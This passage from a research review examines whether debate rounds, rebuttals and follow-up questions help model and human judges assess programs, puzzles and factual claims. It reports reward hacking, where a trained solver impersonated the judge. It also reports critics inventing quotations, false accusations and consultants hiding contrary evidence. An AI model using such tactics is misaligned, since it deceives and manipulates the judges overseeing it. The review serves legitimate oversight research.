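Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' explanations for correct verdicts to test the second condition. In the successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of full debates and 16% of opening-only debates. It mostly summarised the two sides' claims when a critic was present.

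One possible benefit of rebuttals in these figures is that the judges checked more often. The gpt-oss judge did so nearly twice as often in full debates as in opening-only ones, and Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 25% to 53%. Neither judge became noticeably more accurate, so the extra checking may have been poor. No person reviewed Claude Opus's labels, and each rate comes from fewer than 90 verdicts.

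In one successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single root. It received the number of points, n, and a target total, s. Each point's count includes itself and every point below it, and the counts must add up to s. The program attempted a solution whenever s was at least n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other point is attached directly to the root. With three points, this is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so totals of 3 and 4 are impossible.

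Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. In the full debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge recalculated that minimum, tried three points with a target of 3, and found that the program failed. The critic had given the judge a small test it could do, so it didn't have to solve the whole problem.

The gpt-oss judge received an equally good objection in the critic's final speech, which is what a later round is supposed to supply, but rejected it. The program under debate gave correct answers for every n from 1 upwards but printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic raised this case, though it slightly misstated the program's output. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

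Longer debates also sometimes reversed a correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues looked at programs that both debaters had rightly called correct, and that the Qwen3.5-35B judge had approved after the opening-only debate but rejected after the full one. The judge tended to invent a failing test and make arithmetic errors while tracing it. The original prompt had told it to look for failing tests. When the researchers removed those instructions, the full-debate score rose by 1.4 points to match the opening-only score.

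Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The successful pairs also consisted of the most capable models, so general ability could explain much of the pattern.

### From programs to factual claims

A judge can confirm that the objection is sound by tracing three points through the program. Some objections in fact-checking are similar, such as the point about dates in the Nigerian example, but the doubt about definitions of "urban" is much harder to check. The programming and puzzle tasks also have no neutral verdict, so they can't show whether rebuttals make judges too cautious. Elasky and colleagues treat transfer to less clear-cut subjects as an untested hypothesis.

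The critic's role also differs. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree with the proposer, so its opening contained an independent opinion about the answer. In the successful pairs, judges who read that opinion ended up within three points of the critic's own score. A refuting advocate in a fact-check always disagrees, so the judge can learn only from the quality of its argument, and may need to see how each side answers the other to assess that.

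Rebuttals could therefore matter more when the sides are fixed, but judges in Khan and colleagues' fixed-side debates gained nothing after the second round. The one-round debates contained no replies, so the finding that one or two rounds worked best is also little evidence that a first rebuttal helps. Neither experiment combined fixed sides, current models and documents that the judge can read, which is the arrangement most like a modern fact-checking system.

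### Rebuttals during training

All the debaters in these two experiments were given prompts but no training in debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) offers two interpretations of the weak effect of rebuttals. The pessimistic one is that rebuttals add nothing useful, while the optimistic one is that models don't yet know how to use later rounds and might learn if training rewarded them for it.

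Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve problems, using the approval of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. With no critic, the solver soon learned to win the judge's approval instead of solving the problems (reward hacking). For example, it inserted remarks that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy peaked early and then fell.

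Adding a critic rewarded when the judge rejected the solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and held up as training continued. Kenton and colleagues then let the solver answer the critique before the judge decided. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no advantage from this rebuttal.

The rebuttal did help when the judge was weakened. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve a problem by itself. Given only a critique, the judge was easily swayed by a critic that invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Adding a rebuttal brought the judge's verdicts closer to the truth, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

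In its rebuttals, the solver learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues consider the result only tentative evidence for extra turns, although it agrees with the theoretical prediction that later rounds help a judge that can't check the answer on its own.

A rebuttal helped this weakened judge but not Qwen3-4B. One likely reason is that Kenton and colleagues' debaters had trained with the same judge thousands of times, so the critic had learned to mislead the judge and the solver had learned to respond. An untrained critic misleads less, so a rebuttal has less to correct. If so, rebuttals may help more in a system that trains its advocates to win than in one like DebateCV, whose advocates only follow prompts.

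In early training runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques and rebuttals to between 50 and 150 words to keep the debates balanced.

### Three advocates once, or one advocate several times

The money for another round could instead pay for more advocates in the first one. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates* (Bandi and Harrasse, 2024) compares these options on choosing the better of two chatbot answers, rather than on fact-checking. Its one-round design, MORE, gives each answer three advocates. Its multi-round design, SAMRE, gives each answer one advocate and allows up to four rounds, with the judge commenting between rounds. In both designs, the judge scores each side on six criteria, such as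 accuracy and clarity, for a total of up to 120 points.

SAMRE stops once the same answer has led in two consecutive rounds, and it averages the judge's scores over the rounds. In one version, a panel of model jurors then votes on the winner. The table shows how often each method agreed with human experts' preferences in MT-Bench, which covers 80 questions.

| Model | Judge alone | MORE | SAMRE with jurors | SAMRE without jurors |
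|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen | 82% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemini | 83% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 85% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81% | 83% | 85% | 86% |

SAMRE without jurors beat MORE by three or four points with every model. This is the best result for multiple rounds among these experiments, but the extra argument may not be the cause. SAMRE always runs at least two rounds, so it averages at least two sets of scores, and averaging makes the scores less erratic even if the advocates say nothing new. Its advocates also get the judge's comments. Bandi and Harrasse don't report accuracy by round, which would show whether the third and fourth rounds contributed anything. The experts chose the answer they preferred, which may not be the one with the fewest factual errors.

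Bandi and Harrasse's theory favours the other design, which uses several advocates for each answer. According to their score-differentiation theorem, the gap between the two answers' scores is always larger when each side combines the best of several arguments than when each side has a single advocate.

An invented example shows that this can't be true in general. Suppose single advocates score 0.8 and 0.4, a gap of 0.4. With three advocates, the best argument on each side might score 0.9 and 0.85. Both sides have improved, as the theory requires, but the gap has shrunk to 0.05.

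The proof excludes such cases with the assumption that the side already ahead improves more. That assumption fails in the example, where the leader gained 0.1 and the other side gained 0.45. When it holds, adding the larger gain to the larger number must widen the gap, so the assumption already contains nearly the whole conclusion.

Bandi and Harrasse argue that a strong case gives advocates more to build on. But scores can't exceed 1, so an answer at 0.8 has little room to improve. Choosing the best of several arguments also helps most when the arguments vary widely. Suppose one side's arguments score anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 with equal probability, and the other side's anywhere from 0 to 0.8. A single argument then averages 0.8 for the first side and 0.4 for the second, while the best of three averages 0.9 and 0.6, so the gap narrows from 0.4 to 0.3.

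The theorem gives no reason to expect better verdicts, even where it holds. If the leading side always gains more, it stays ahead and the judge picks the same winner as before. A wrong answer that led by 0.1 now leads by more. The experiments also suggest that the assumption often fails in practice, since otherwise the two designs would have picked the same winners and scored the same.

A second result, about longer debates, has a similar weakness. Bandi and Harrasse prove that the gap between the scores approaches its maximum as the rounds continue, but the proof assumes that almost every round widens the gap. A judge that counts an argument again each time it is repeated would also widen the gap, becoming more certain without becoming more accurate. In one prompt, they ask the judge for feedback that will "lead to more divergent scores in future rounds".

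### Consensus debates and voting

In an early study of consensus debates, Du and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic improved with more rounds but levelled off after about four. Later results from Choi and colleagues were even less favourable to extra rounds.

Much of the benefit can come from a single exchange. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, asked pairs of small models whether the behaviour in a short story fitted the etiquette of a particular country. Each model gave an answer, commented on the other's and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, decided. This one exchange beat the single-model baselines in 20 of 21 pairings. But Gemma-2-27B scored 79.2% by itself, and only two pairings matched it, so asking the larger model directly would have been more accurate in most cases.

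The same amount of computation could go to voting instead. Voting usually did better than Choi and colleagues' debates and beat Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal, but neither comparison involved two advocates who answer each other before a judge.

Khan and colleagues came closer to that case by taking several votes from the judge on the same debates. Taking three votes from GPT-4-Turbo instead of one raised accuracy by about four points and removed 19% of its errors, but more than three votes added nothing. Another round of their debate required 32 new drafts, 16 from each side, and did not improve accuracy. In consultancy, accuracy fell by up to half a point with repeated votes. A judge that has heard only one side probably makes much the same mistake each time, so voting can't correct it.

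## Experiments on follow-up questions

In an ordinary extra round, the advocates choose what to discuss and often repeat themselves. A follow-up question lets someone else choose the subject. Researchers have tested questions that ask an advocate to clarify its case, probe a statement for contradictions, or help a system work out what it still needs to look up.

One claim can illustrate all three kinds of question. In 2022, a Facebook post showed a pile-up of cars and trucks and placed it at a junction in Eminence, Indiana. PolitiFact traced the picture to Fort Worth, Texas, where 133 vehicles had crashed after freezing rain a year earlier. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses this fact-check as an example of its data. If two advocates debated the claim, the judge could ask the supporting one which detail in the picture shows that it was taken in Eminence.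 An examiner could ask how many vehicles crashed and then how many lanes the road has, hoping to find a contradiction. A system with a search tool could ask itself when the picture first appeared online. Only the last question is likely to reveal that the crash happened in Texas, because the other two depend on what the advocate knows or is willing to reveal.

### Questions from the judge

In their debates about stories, Khan and colleagues compared a static format, in which the judge read only the finished transcript, with an interactive one, in which the judge could comment after each round, for instance to ask for clarification or question one of the debaters. Both sides could see these comments in the transcript.

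Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are least sure about. Their review of the wrong verdicts suggests that the debaters' arguments were often the problem. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had not responded properly to its opponent. It had failed to address a judge's question in only 5%, although that share would be higher if static debates, which did not allow questions, were excluded.

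Khan and colleagues tested model judges on 400 questions about stories. Every judge was less accurate after an interactive debate, in which GPT-4-Turbo asked follow-up questions, than after a static debate without them. The other models judged the same transcripts as GPT-4-Turbo, so weaker judges could not ask about what confused them. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether one model's questions help another model decide.

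Khan and colleagues saw a possible benefit for calibration when GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates from their human study. The model was generally overconfident, but less so when people had asked questions during the debate. They think this is probably because the model could read the human judges' messages, which can include opinions as well as questions. In an older collection of debates between people, judges often wrote which answer they were leaning towards, and Khan and colleagues deleted the last message from a judge before using those debates as training data. The better calibration may therefore come from a second opinion in the transcript, which a system could get without any questions.

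### Why questioning might help with a single advocate

In consultancy, where the judge questions the single advocate between turns, model judges became more accurate as the exchange got longer, which did not happen with debates.

Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge defers less to the consultant as the questions accumulate. One of their measurements fits this explanation: consultants became less persuasive over the rounds, whether their answer was right or wrong.

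A judge can become more accurate by trusting all consultants less. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all consultants are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right consultants' answers and 80% of the wrong ones'. Its verdict is then correct 55% of the time. If questioning lowers these acceptance rates to 80% and 60%, its verdict is correct 60% of the time, because rejections rise by 10 percentage points for right answers but by 20 for wrong ones.

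The human study also gives some reason to think that questions help more by raising the judge's suspicion than by the answers they get. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have refuted it. The judge then could not tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or none existed.

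But the hypothesis remains untested, because each extra round of consultancy added both a question and another argument. More text from a consultant with a weak case might expose the weakness even if the judge asked nothing. Khan and colleagues did not run consultancies of the same length without questions, which would separate these explanations. In their "static" consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo still asked questions, and a person gave only the final verdict. Replacing its questions with a person's made no significant difference.

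If follow-up questions help mainly by making the judge more suspicious, that would help explain why they didn't improve debates. Each advocate's opponent already gives the judge reasons to doubt it, and a refuting advocate that has read the story can ask about a missing passage more precisely than a judge that hasn't.

Two other studies involve a judge who asks questions, but neither isolates the effect of those questions. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, added a judge to two advocates who debated contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Accuracy rose in all three setups in which one model played every role. The baseline had no judge, so the gain could come entirely from having a third participant weigh the arguments and choose the label. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people questioned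 debaters about COVID-19 claims, but the study compared debate with a single adviser.

### Questions from an examiner

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system in which one language model questions another, an idea taken from the cross-examination of witnesses. One model, the examinee, answers a factual question and states its answer as a claim. A second model, the examiner, questions the examinee, trying to find contradictions, and decides whether the claim is correct. Both can be copies of the same model with different instructions. The system uses no documents and has no opposing advocates.

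In one example, the examinee stated that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. The examiner first asked, among other things, whether Roman emperors commonly wore beards, and the examinee answered that they didn't. The examiner then asked whether any records or paintings show Augustus with a beard. The examinee replied that it knew of none, and the examiner rejected the claim.

After each set of answers, the system asks the examiner whether it has follow-up questions. If it does, the examiner writes them and the examinee answers. This repeats until the examiner has no more questions or five turns have passed, and the examiner must then answer "correct" or "incorrect". On average, an examination contained six or seven questions and between one and two sets of follow-ups. In 9% to 15% of cases the examiner gave no clear decision, which Cohen and colleagues counted as a rejection.

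Cohen and colleagues measured how well the examiner caught false claims. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the share of all false claims that the examiner rejected. When they simply asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT whether it was sure of its claims about facts from the LAMA test set, precision was 82.3% but recall was only 25.2%, because the model usually stood by its false claims. A single cross-examination raised recall to 70.7%, with a similar precision of 85.1%.

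The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, for GPT-3 in both roles. The best alternative is the highest-scoring method without an examiner on each set. The last column gives the result of a majority vote over three examinations.

| Question set | Best alternative | Examiner, no follow-ups | Examiner with follow-ups | Vote over three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 56.2 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
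| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Natural Questions | 63.4 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| PopQA | 64.9 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the first set of questions. On Natural Questions, a single examination scored 68.5 with follow-ups and 68.3 without, a difference of 0.2 points. Cohen and colleagues describe a large drop without follow-ups, such as from 78 to 68.3 on this set, but the 78 comes from the vote over three examinations. Across the three pairings of models and four question sets, removing follow-ups lowered F1 every time, usually by less than two points and at most by about four.

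The vote did depend on follow-ups in one respect, because the system made its three examinations differ by sampling different follow-up questions each time. Asking several independent lines of questions and voting therefore helped more than extending one line. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether varying the opening questions would have worked as well.

More questions may not expose a false claim if the examinee's other errors are consistent with it. Cohen and colleagues reviewed cases in which the examiner had accepted a false claim, and in about 80% of them the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly. One false claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee said eight, each where three edges meet. That answer describes a cube, but it agrees with the original claim.

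The theory of cross-examination also requires a copy of the debater that does not know what has happened since it made its statement. Cohen and colleagues' examinee sees the earlier questions and answers, so it can keep its answers consistent. An advocate in a fact-check may also be inconsistent because it argues for a side it may not believe. A contradiction therefore shows that the advocate's case is flawed, but it is weaker evidence against the claim than a contradiction from a model reporting what it believes.

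A later paper, *Cross-Examiner* by Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), breaks a model's explanation into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and turns combinations of them into yes-or-no questions. The system also predicts which answer to each question would be consistent with the explanation. In their test, a model had read that one guest at a charity dinner was donating items for an auction and another was handing out flyers. The model chose the second guest as the one "giving", although its explanation said that the first was giving items and the second was giving information. The system asked whether donating items implies giving items. The answer consistent with the explanation is yes, which conflicts with the model's conclusion.

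Human raters gave full marks to 45% of the questions from the best version of this system, compared with 38% when a language model wrote them without the extra steps. Full marks meant that the question could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. The test used only 20 starting questions and measured the quality of the follow-ups, not whether they led to better verdicts. When the system wrote three questions at once instead of one, the share with full marks fell from 37.5% to 21.7%.

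*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) also relies on consistency, but compares answers across models and reworded prompts.

### Questions about what to look up next

A system that asks itself questions can search for the answers instead of relying on an advocate. It uses what it finds to decide what to ask next, much like renewed retrieval without the debate. The natural comparison is with a system that writes all its questions at the start, when it has read only the claim.

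Malon (2024) made this comparison in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web*, using the first 200 claims of AVeriTeC's development set. The system turns a question into a web search, picks the best of ten results, and has GPT-4o answer the question from that page. GPT-4o then either declares the claim true or false, or asks another question, up to five in total. In a final call, GPT-4o reads all the questions and answers and gives the verdict. The table also gives the stricter AVeriTeC score, which takes the evidence into account.

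| How the system writes its questions | Right verdicts | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 70.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 72.0% | 38.5% |
| First question by a trained model, then GPT-4o, one at a time | 75.0% | 49.5% |

Malon compares the first and last rows and attributes the gain to asking questions in sequence. But the last system also gets its first question from a small model that Malon trained on the annotators' questions. The first two rows differ only in whether GPT-4o sees earlier answers before writing more questions, and seeing them produced three more correct verdicts out of 200. Adding the trained model produced another six. Annotators usually began by rephrasing the claim as a question, and the small model learned to do the same, while GPT-4o's first question tended to be more complicated.

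Another of Malon's tests comes close to showing a judge the same round twice. When the system reached a decision before asking five questions, Malon filled the remaining places in the list. Accuracy was 74.5% with no added entries, 71.0% with repeats of the existing questions and answers, and 75.0% with reworded questions and freshly searched answers. The drop with repeats is only seven claims, so it could be chance, but a drop is what one would expect if the final model counts repeated evidence again.

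All of these versions could output only two labels, "supported" and "refuted". When Malon allowed all four labels, accuracy fell to 41.5%. GPT-4o chose "not enough evidence" too often, even after a process designed to find the missing evidence.

Rolinger and Liu (2025), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, use provisional verdicts to decide when to stop asking questions. Their system, built on Qwen2.5-14B, starts with several questions about a claim and follows each one separately. For each question, it finds several documents, merges the answers and gives a provisional verdict. If the verdict is "not enough evidence", it asks another question. Any other verdict ends that line of questioning. The system then combines the verdicts from all the lines by majority vote.

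Under this rule, the system gave a final verdict of "not enough evidence" on only 10 of the 500 development claims, and all ten verdicts were wrong. It also did much better on refuted claims (F1 of 82.4) than on supported ones (61.5). Rolinger and Liu suspect that it sometimes refutes a claim because the first search finds no support for it, when another question would have found some. They did not compare their system with one that asks the same number of questions all at once, so its scores don't show what the extra questions contributed.

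### When the order of questions matters

Shukla and colleagues tested asking questions in sequence on a wider range of claims, with the evidence fixed. One agent in their system reads the claim and the answers so far and writes the next question, and a second agent answers it from the evidence. Once the first agent has no more questions or has asked ten, a third agent gives the verdict based only on the questions and answers.

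One claim was that *The Shame of the Cities* exposed organised crime in Minneapolis and that its author died before the author of *L'Opoponax*. The system had to ask who wrote the two books before it could ask when Lincoln Steffens and Monique Wittig died. With a final question, it confirmed that the first book exposed crime in Minneapolis, and it correctly labelled the claim as supported.

Shukla and colleagues compared this with a version that writes all its questions at once. The table shows macro-F1. Like FEVEROUS, HOVER contains claims based on Wikipedia, many of which combine facts from several pages. RAWFC has news claims with three labels, and LIAR-RAW has political claims with five.

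| Test set | Phi-4: at once | Phi-4: in sequence | Llama-3.1-70B: at once | Llama-3.1-70B: in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 68.3 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| FEVEROUS | 88.5 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 90.6 |
| RAWFC | 63.9 | 67.5 | 71.7 | 59.2 |
| LIAR-RAW | 32.8 | 29.3 | 36.3 | 25.4 |

Asking questions in sequence worked better than asking them all at once on both Wikipedia sets with both models, even though the all-at-once version made three attempts at each claim and took a majority vote. The gain of three to four points is therefore probably real, and it occurs where the system often needs an earlier answer before it can ask a later question.

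On the political claims, asking at once was better with both models. The vote over three attempts may explain some of this, but 11 points with Llama is a lot for a vote to add. The verdicts on LIAR-RAW also depend less on a chain of facts. Deciding whether a statement is half true or mostly true requires considering the whole context, and a few narrow questions may leave out important parts of it.

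A single call to Llama-3.1-70B, with the evidence given directly, scored 78.3 on RAWFC and 32.9 on LIAR-RAW, also higher than the same model asking questions in sequence. The evidence in both sets is the fact-checkers' own explanation, which can give away the verdict to a model that reads all of it. Shukla and colleagues also built a set of 2,982 political claims from PolitiFact and removed such giveaways by hand. On the test portion, the questioning system scored 41.6 and the single call 31.6. With the giveaways left in, the single call scored higher, at 57.2 to 45.0. Asking questions in sequence may therefore be more useful for political claims than the LIAR-RAW results suggest, provided the evidence doesn't already contain the verdict.

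Asking more than about ten questions brought no further benefit, and some questions did harm. One claim was that the artist Ghassan Muhsen had held about 50 solo and joint shows. According to the evidence, he had held more than 18 solo shows and more than 30 joint ones, so 50 was a reasonable approximation. But the questions isolated the number, which led the system to treat it as an error. It asked whether he had held about 50, answered that he had held "over 48", and labelled the claim as refuted.

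### A judge that can check a few facts

A judge could also put its questions to a reliable source instead of an advocate. In 2026, a researcher tested this with 106 questions about three invented worlds, each described in one page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge saw only the transcript. Before deciding, it could ask another copy of the model, which had the description, whether the description supported particular statements. That copy could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

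Judges with different numbers of checks read the same 318 transcripts, so the debates themselves did not vary. The table shows how often the judge chose the wrong answer.

| Judge | No checks | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. The larger judge made no errors when it could ask 20 questions, but that test covered only 39 debates.

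The researcher read the cases in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began with a misleading reply about a true or nearly true statement from the honest side. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed. The reply should have been "not addressed" but was "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

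The smaller judge mostly made a different mistake. In about 80% of its new errors, it checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side, found that the source confirmed it, and concluded that this side had the better case. A judge could make the same mistake with the Nigerian claim, since a check would confirm that a source gives 36% without showing that the figure is too old to matter.

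The larger judge had almost no room to improve, because it was right 98% of the time without any checks. Even a small rate of bad replies was bound to lower its accuracy more than good replies could raise it. The smaller judge lost accuracy too, even though it had plenty of room to improve. A more careful source might fix the larger judge's problem. Fixing the smaller judge's problem depends on it picking a statement that would decide the question, which is hard with only one or two checks.

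This experiment and the story debates by Khan and colleagues most clearly isolate the effect of a judge's questions, and neither found that the questions improved accuracy. An examiner's follow-up questions had a small benefit of their own, but this was measured only in 2023 models answering from memory. Malon and Shukla and colleagues roughly isolated the effect of asking questions about what to look up in sequence, and found that it helped mainly when one answer determines the next question. Rolinger and Liu tested such questions only as part of a larger system. None of these experiments added an examiner to a debate between advocates with fixed sides, so the format closest to courtroom cross-examination has the least evidence.

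## Studies with human judges and readers

Most judges in the experiments so far were language models, but a newsroom would probably want an editor to give the verdict and might publish some of the argument for its readers. Later rounds could help people more than models, since most people know little about most claims and need time to take in an argument. The evidence for this is limited, since only one of the studies below asked the same people for a verdict before and after a round of rebuttals, and it used questions about stories rather than factual claims.

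### Debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the shortest kind of debate. They paid writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, with one to three quotations as support. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

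Quotations improved the workers' accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, 72% to 74% with quotations, and 68% to 72% with both quotations and arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they distrusted and ignored the arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. Parrish and colleagues thought that adding rebuttals might make the arguments more useful, because neither argument responded to the other.

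Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Writers added a rebuttal to each argument. Sixteen judges, selected for accuracy in a trial run, gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, with up to five minutes for each. In a comparison condition, judges saw quotations but no arguments at either stage.

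With arguments, judges were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards. With quotations alone, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. In another version, the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. The share of right answers then rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the rebuttals, but it rose almost as much without any arguments, from 63.3% to 66.7%. Most of the increase probably came from judges taking a second look at the question.

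Debate did help human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The study recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the story. In every round, the judge stated how probable each answer was and decided whether to continue, and could also question either side. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. Each extra round carried a small penalty for the judge, so a judge who had put 80% on the right answer needed to reach about 83% to make up for the penalty of another round.

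Differences between the studies may explain their different results. The judges in both studies by Parrish and colleagues could search the story themselves, so the arguments had less to add. The judges in the later study by Michael and colleagues couldn't, and in 91% of debates their initial estimates were within five percentage points of 50%. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with showing judges the same quotations without the arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a single adviser who was wrong half the time and could leave out inconvenient passages. Some of debate's ten-point advantage in the later study may therefore have come from judges seeing both sides' quotations. The debaters in that study were also more practised and answered each other over several rounds. The judge's questions are a less likely explanation, since Khan and colleagues later found that people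 judged equally well without them.

Michael and colleagues give one reason to think another round can help. In a third of the incorrect verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. But correct verdicts may often have followed short debates too, so this doesn't show how many errors another round would have prevented.

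Human judges did no better with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that a model judge's verdicts were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came much closer to a real fact-check. They chose 121 true or false claims from Check-COVID and had two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds. The debaters could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side, but the judges had to rely on the arguments alone. In each round, after both debaters had written, the judge had to write a response of at least 50 characters, which could be a question. The consultancies, which used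 a single copy of GPT-4o, also had three rounds.

The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each taking about 11 minutes. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after these sessions.

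| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the scores of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Mainstream judges scored 15 points higher after debates than after consultancies, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their scores. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

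Consultants often changed judges' minds, in both directions. When a judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge kept the right answer only about half the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Hearing both sides seems to have protected judges from bad advice, and that protection may not need three rounds.

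Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always states 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. The judges therefore did worse than the 0.25 baseline before the debates and slightly better than it afterwards. The exact values are hard to interpret because of the confidence scale. A judge who answered "true" with a confidence of 20 presumably meant "I'm not sure", but the score counts this as an 80% chance of being wrong.

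The order of the experiment and the selection of judges may have favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Accuracy at the start was similar in both conditions, so the debate judges didn't know much more about the claims.

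The study also can't separate the effect of debating from the effect of debating longer. Every debate had three rounds with a turn for the judge in each, and judges recorded their belief only at the start and the end. The whole seven-point gain might have occurred by the end of the opening statements. The study also had no group that read the debates without asking questions.

### What the judges asked

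Rahman and colleagues printed in full a few sessions chosen because the judge changed sides. These transcripts show what people asked and what answers they got, but not how often questions helped.

One claim was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to COVID-19. A sceptical judge at first leaned towards "false", which matched the dataset's label. In round one, the refuting side conceded that men may produce more antibodies initially but argued that they lose them faster. The judge asked the supporting side whether its figures were for initial or maintained levels, which was the point in dispute. The supporting side replied that the claim was about initial levels and cited the same two studies again. The judge then asked the refuting side about the limitations of its studies and got no answer. The final verdict was "true", and the judge's confidence rose from 53 to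 78. The verdict counted as an error, but it was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous claim.

Another claim was that most patients who recover from the virus make antibodies. In its opening, the refuting side undermined its own case by citing a study in which 94% of patients had raised antibody levels. The judge, who had started at "false", asked whether antibodies really last for decades. Much of the remaining debate was about how long they last, which the claim doesn't mention. The judge reached the right verdict, but the most useful figure, the 94%, had been available since round one.

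In one consultancy, the judge asked a sensible question but was misled by an evasive answer. The consultant was arguing against a true claim, that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The consultant admitted that they recirculate air but replied that no study had linked this to infections, a link that wasn't part of the claim. The judge went from 75% confidence in the right answer to 100% confidence in the wrong one. An opponent would probably have pointed out the change of subject.

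### Models that imitate the judges

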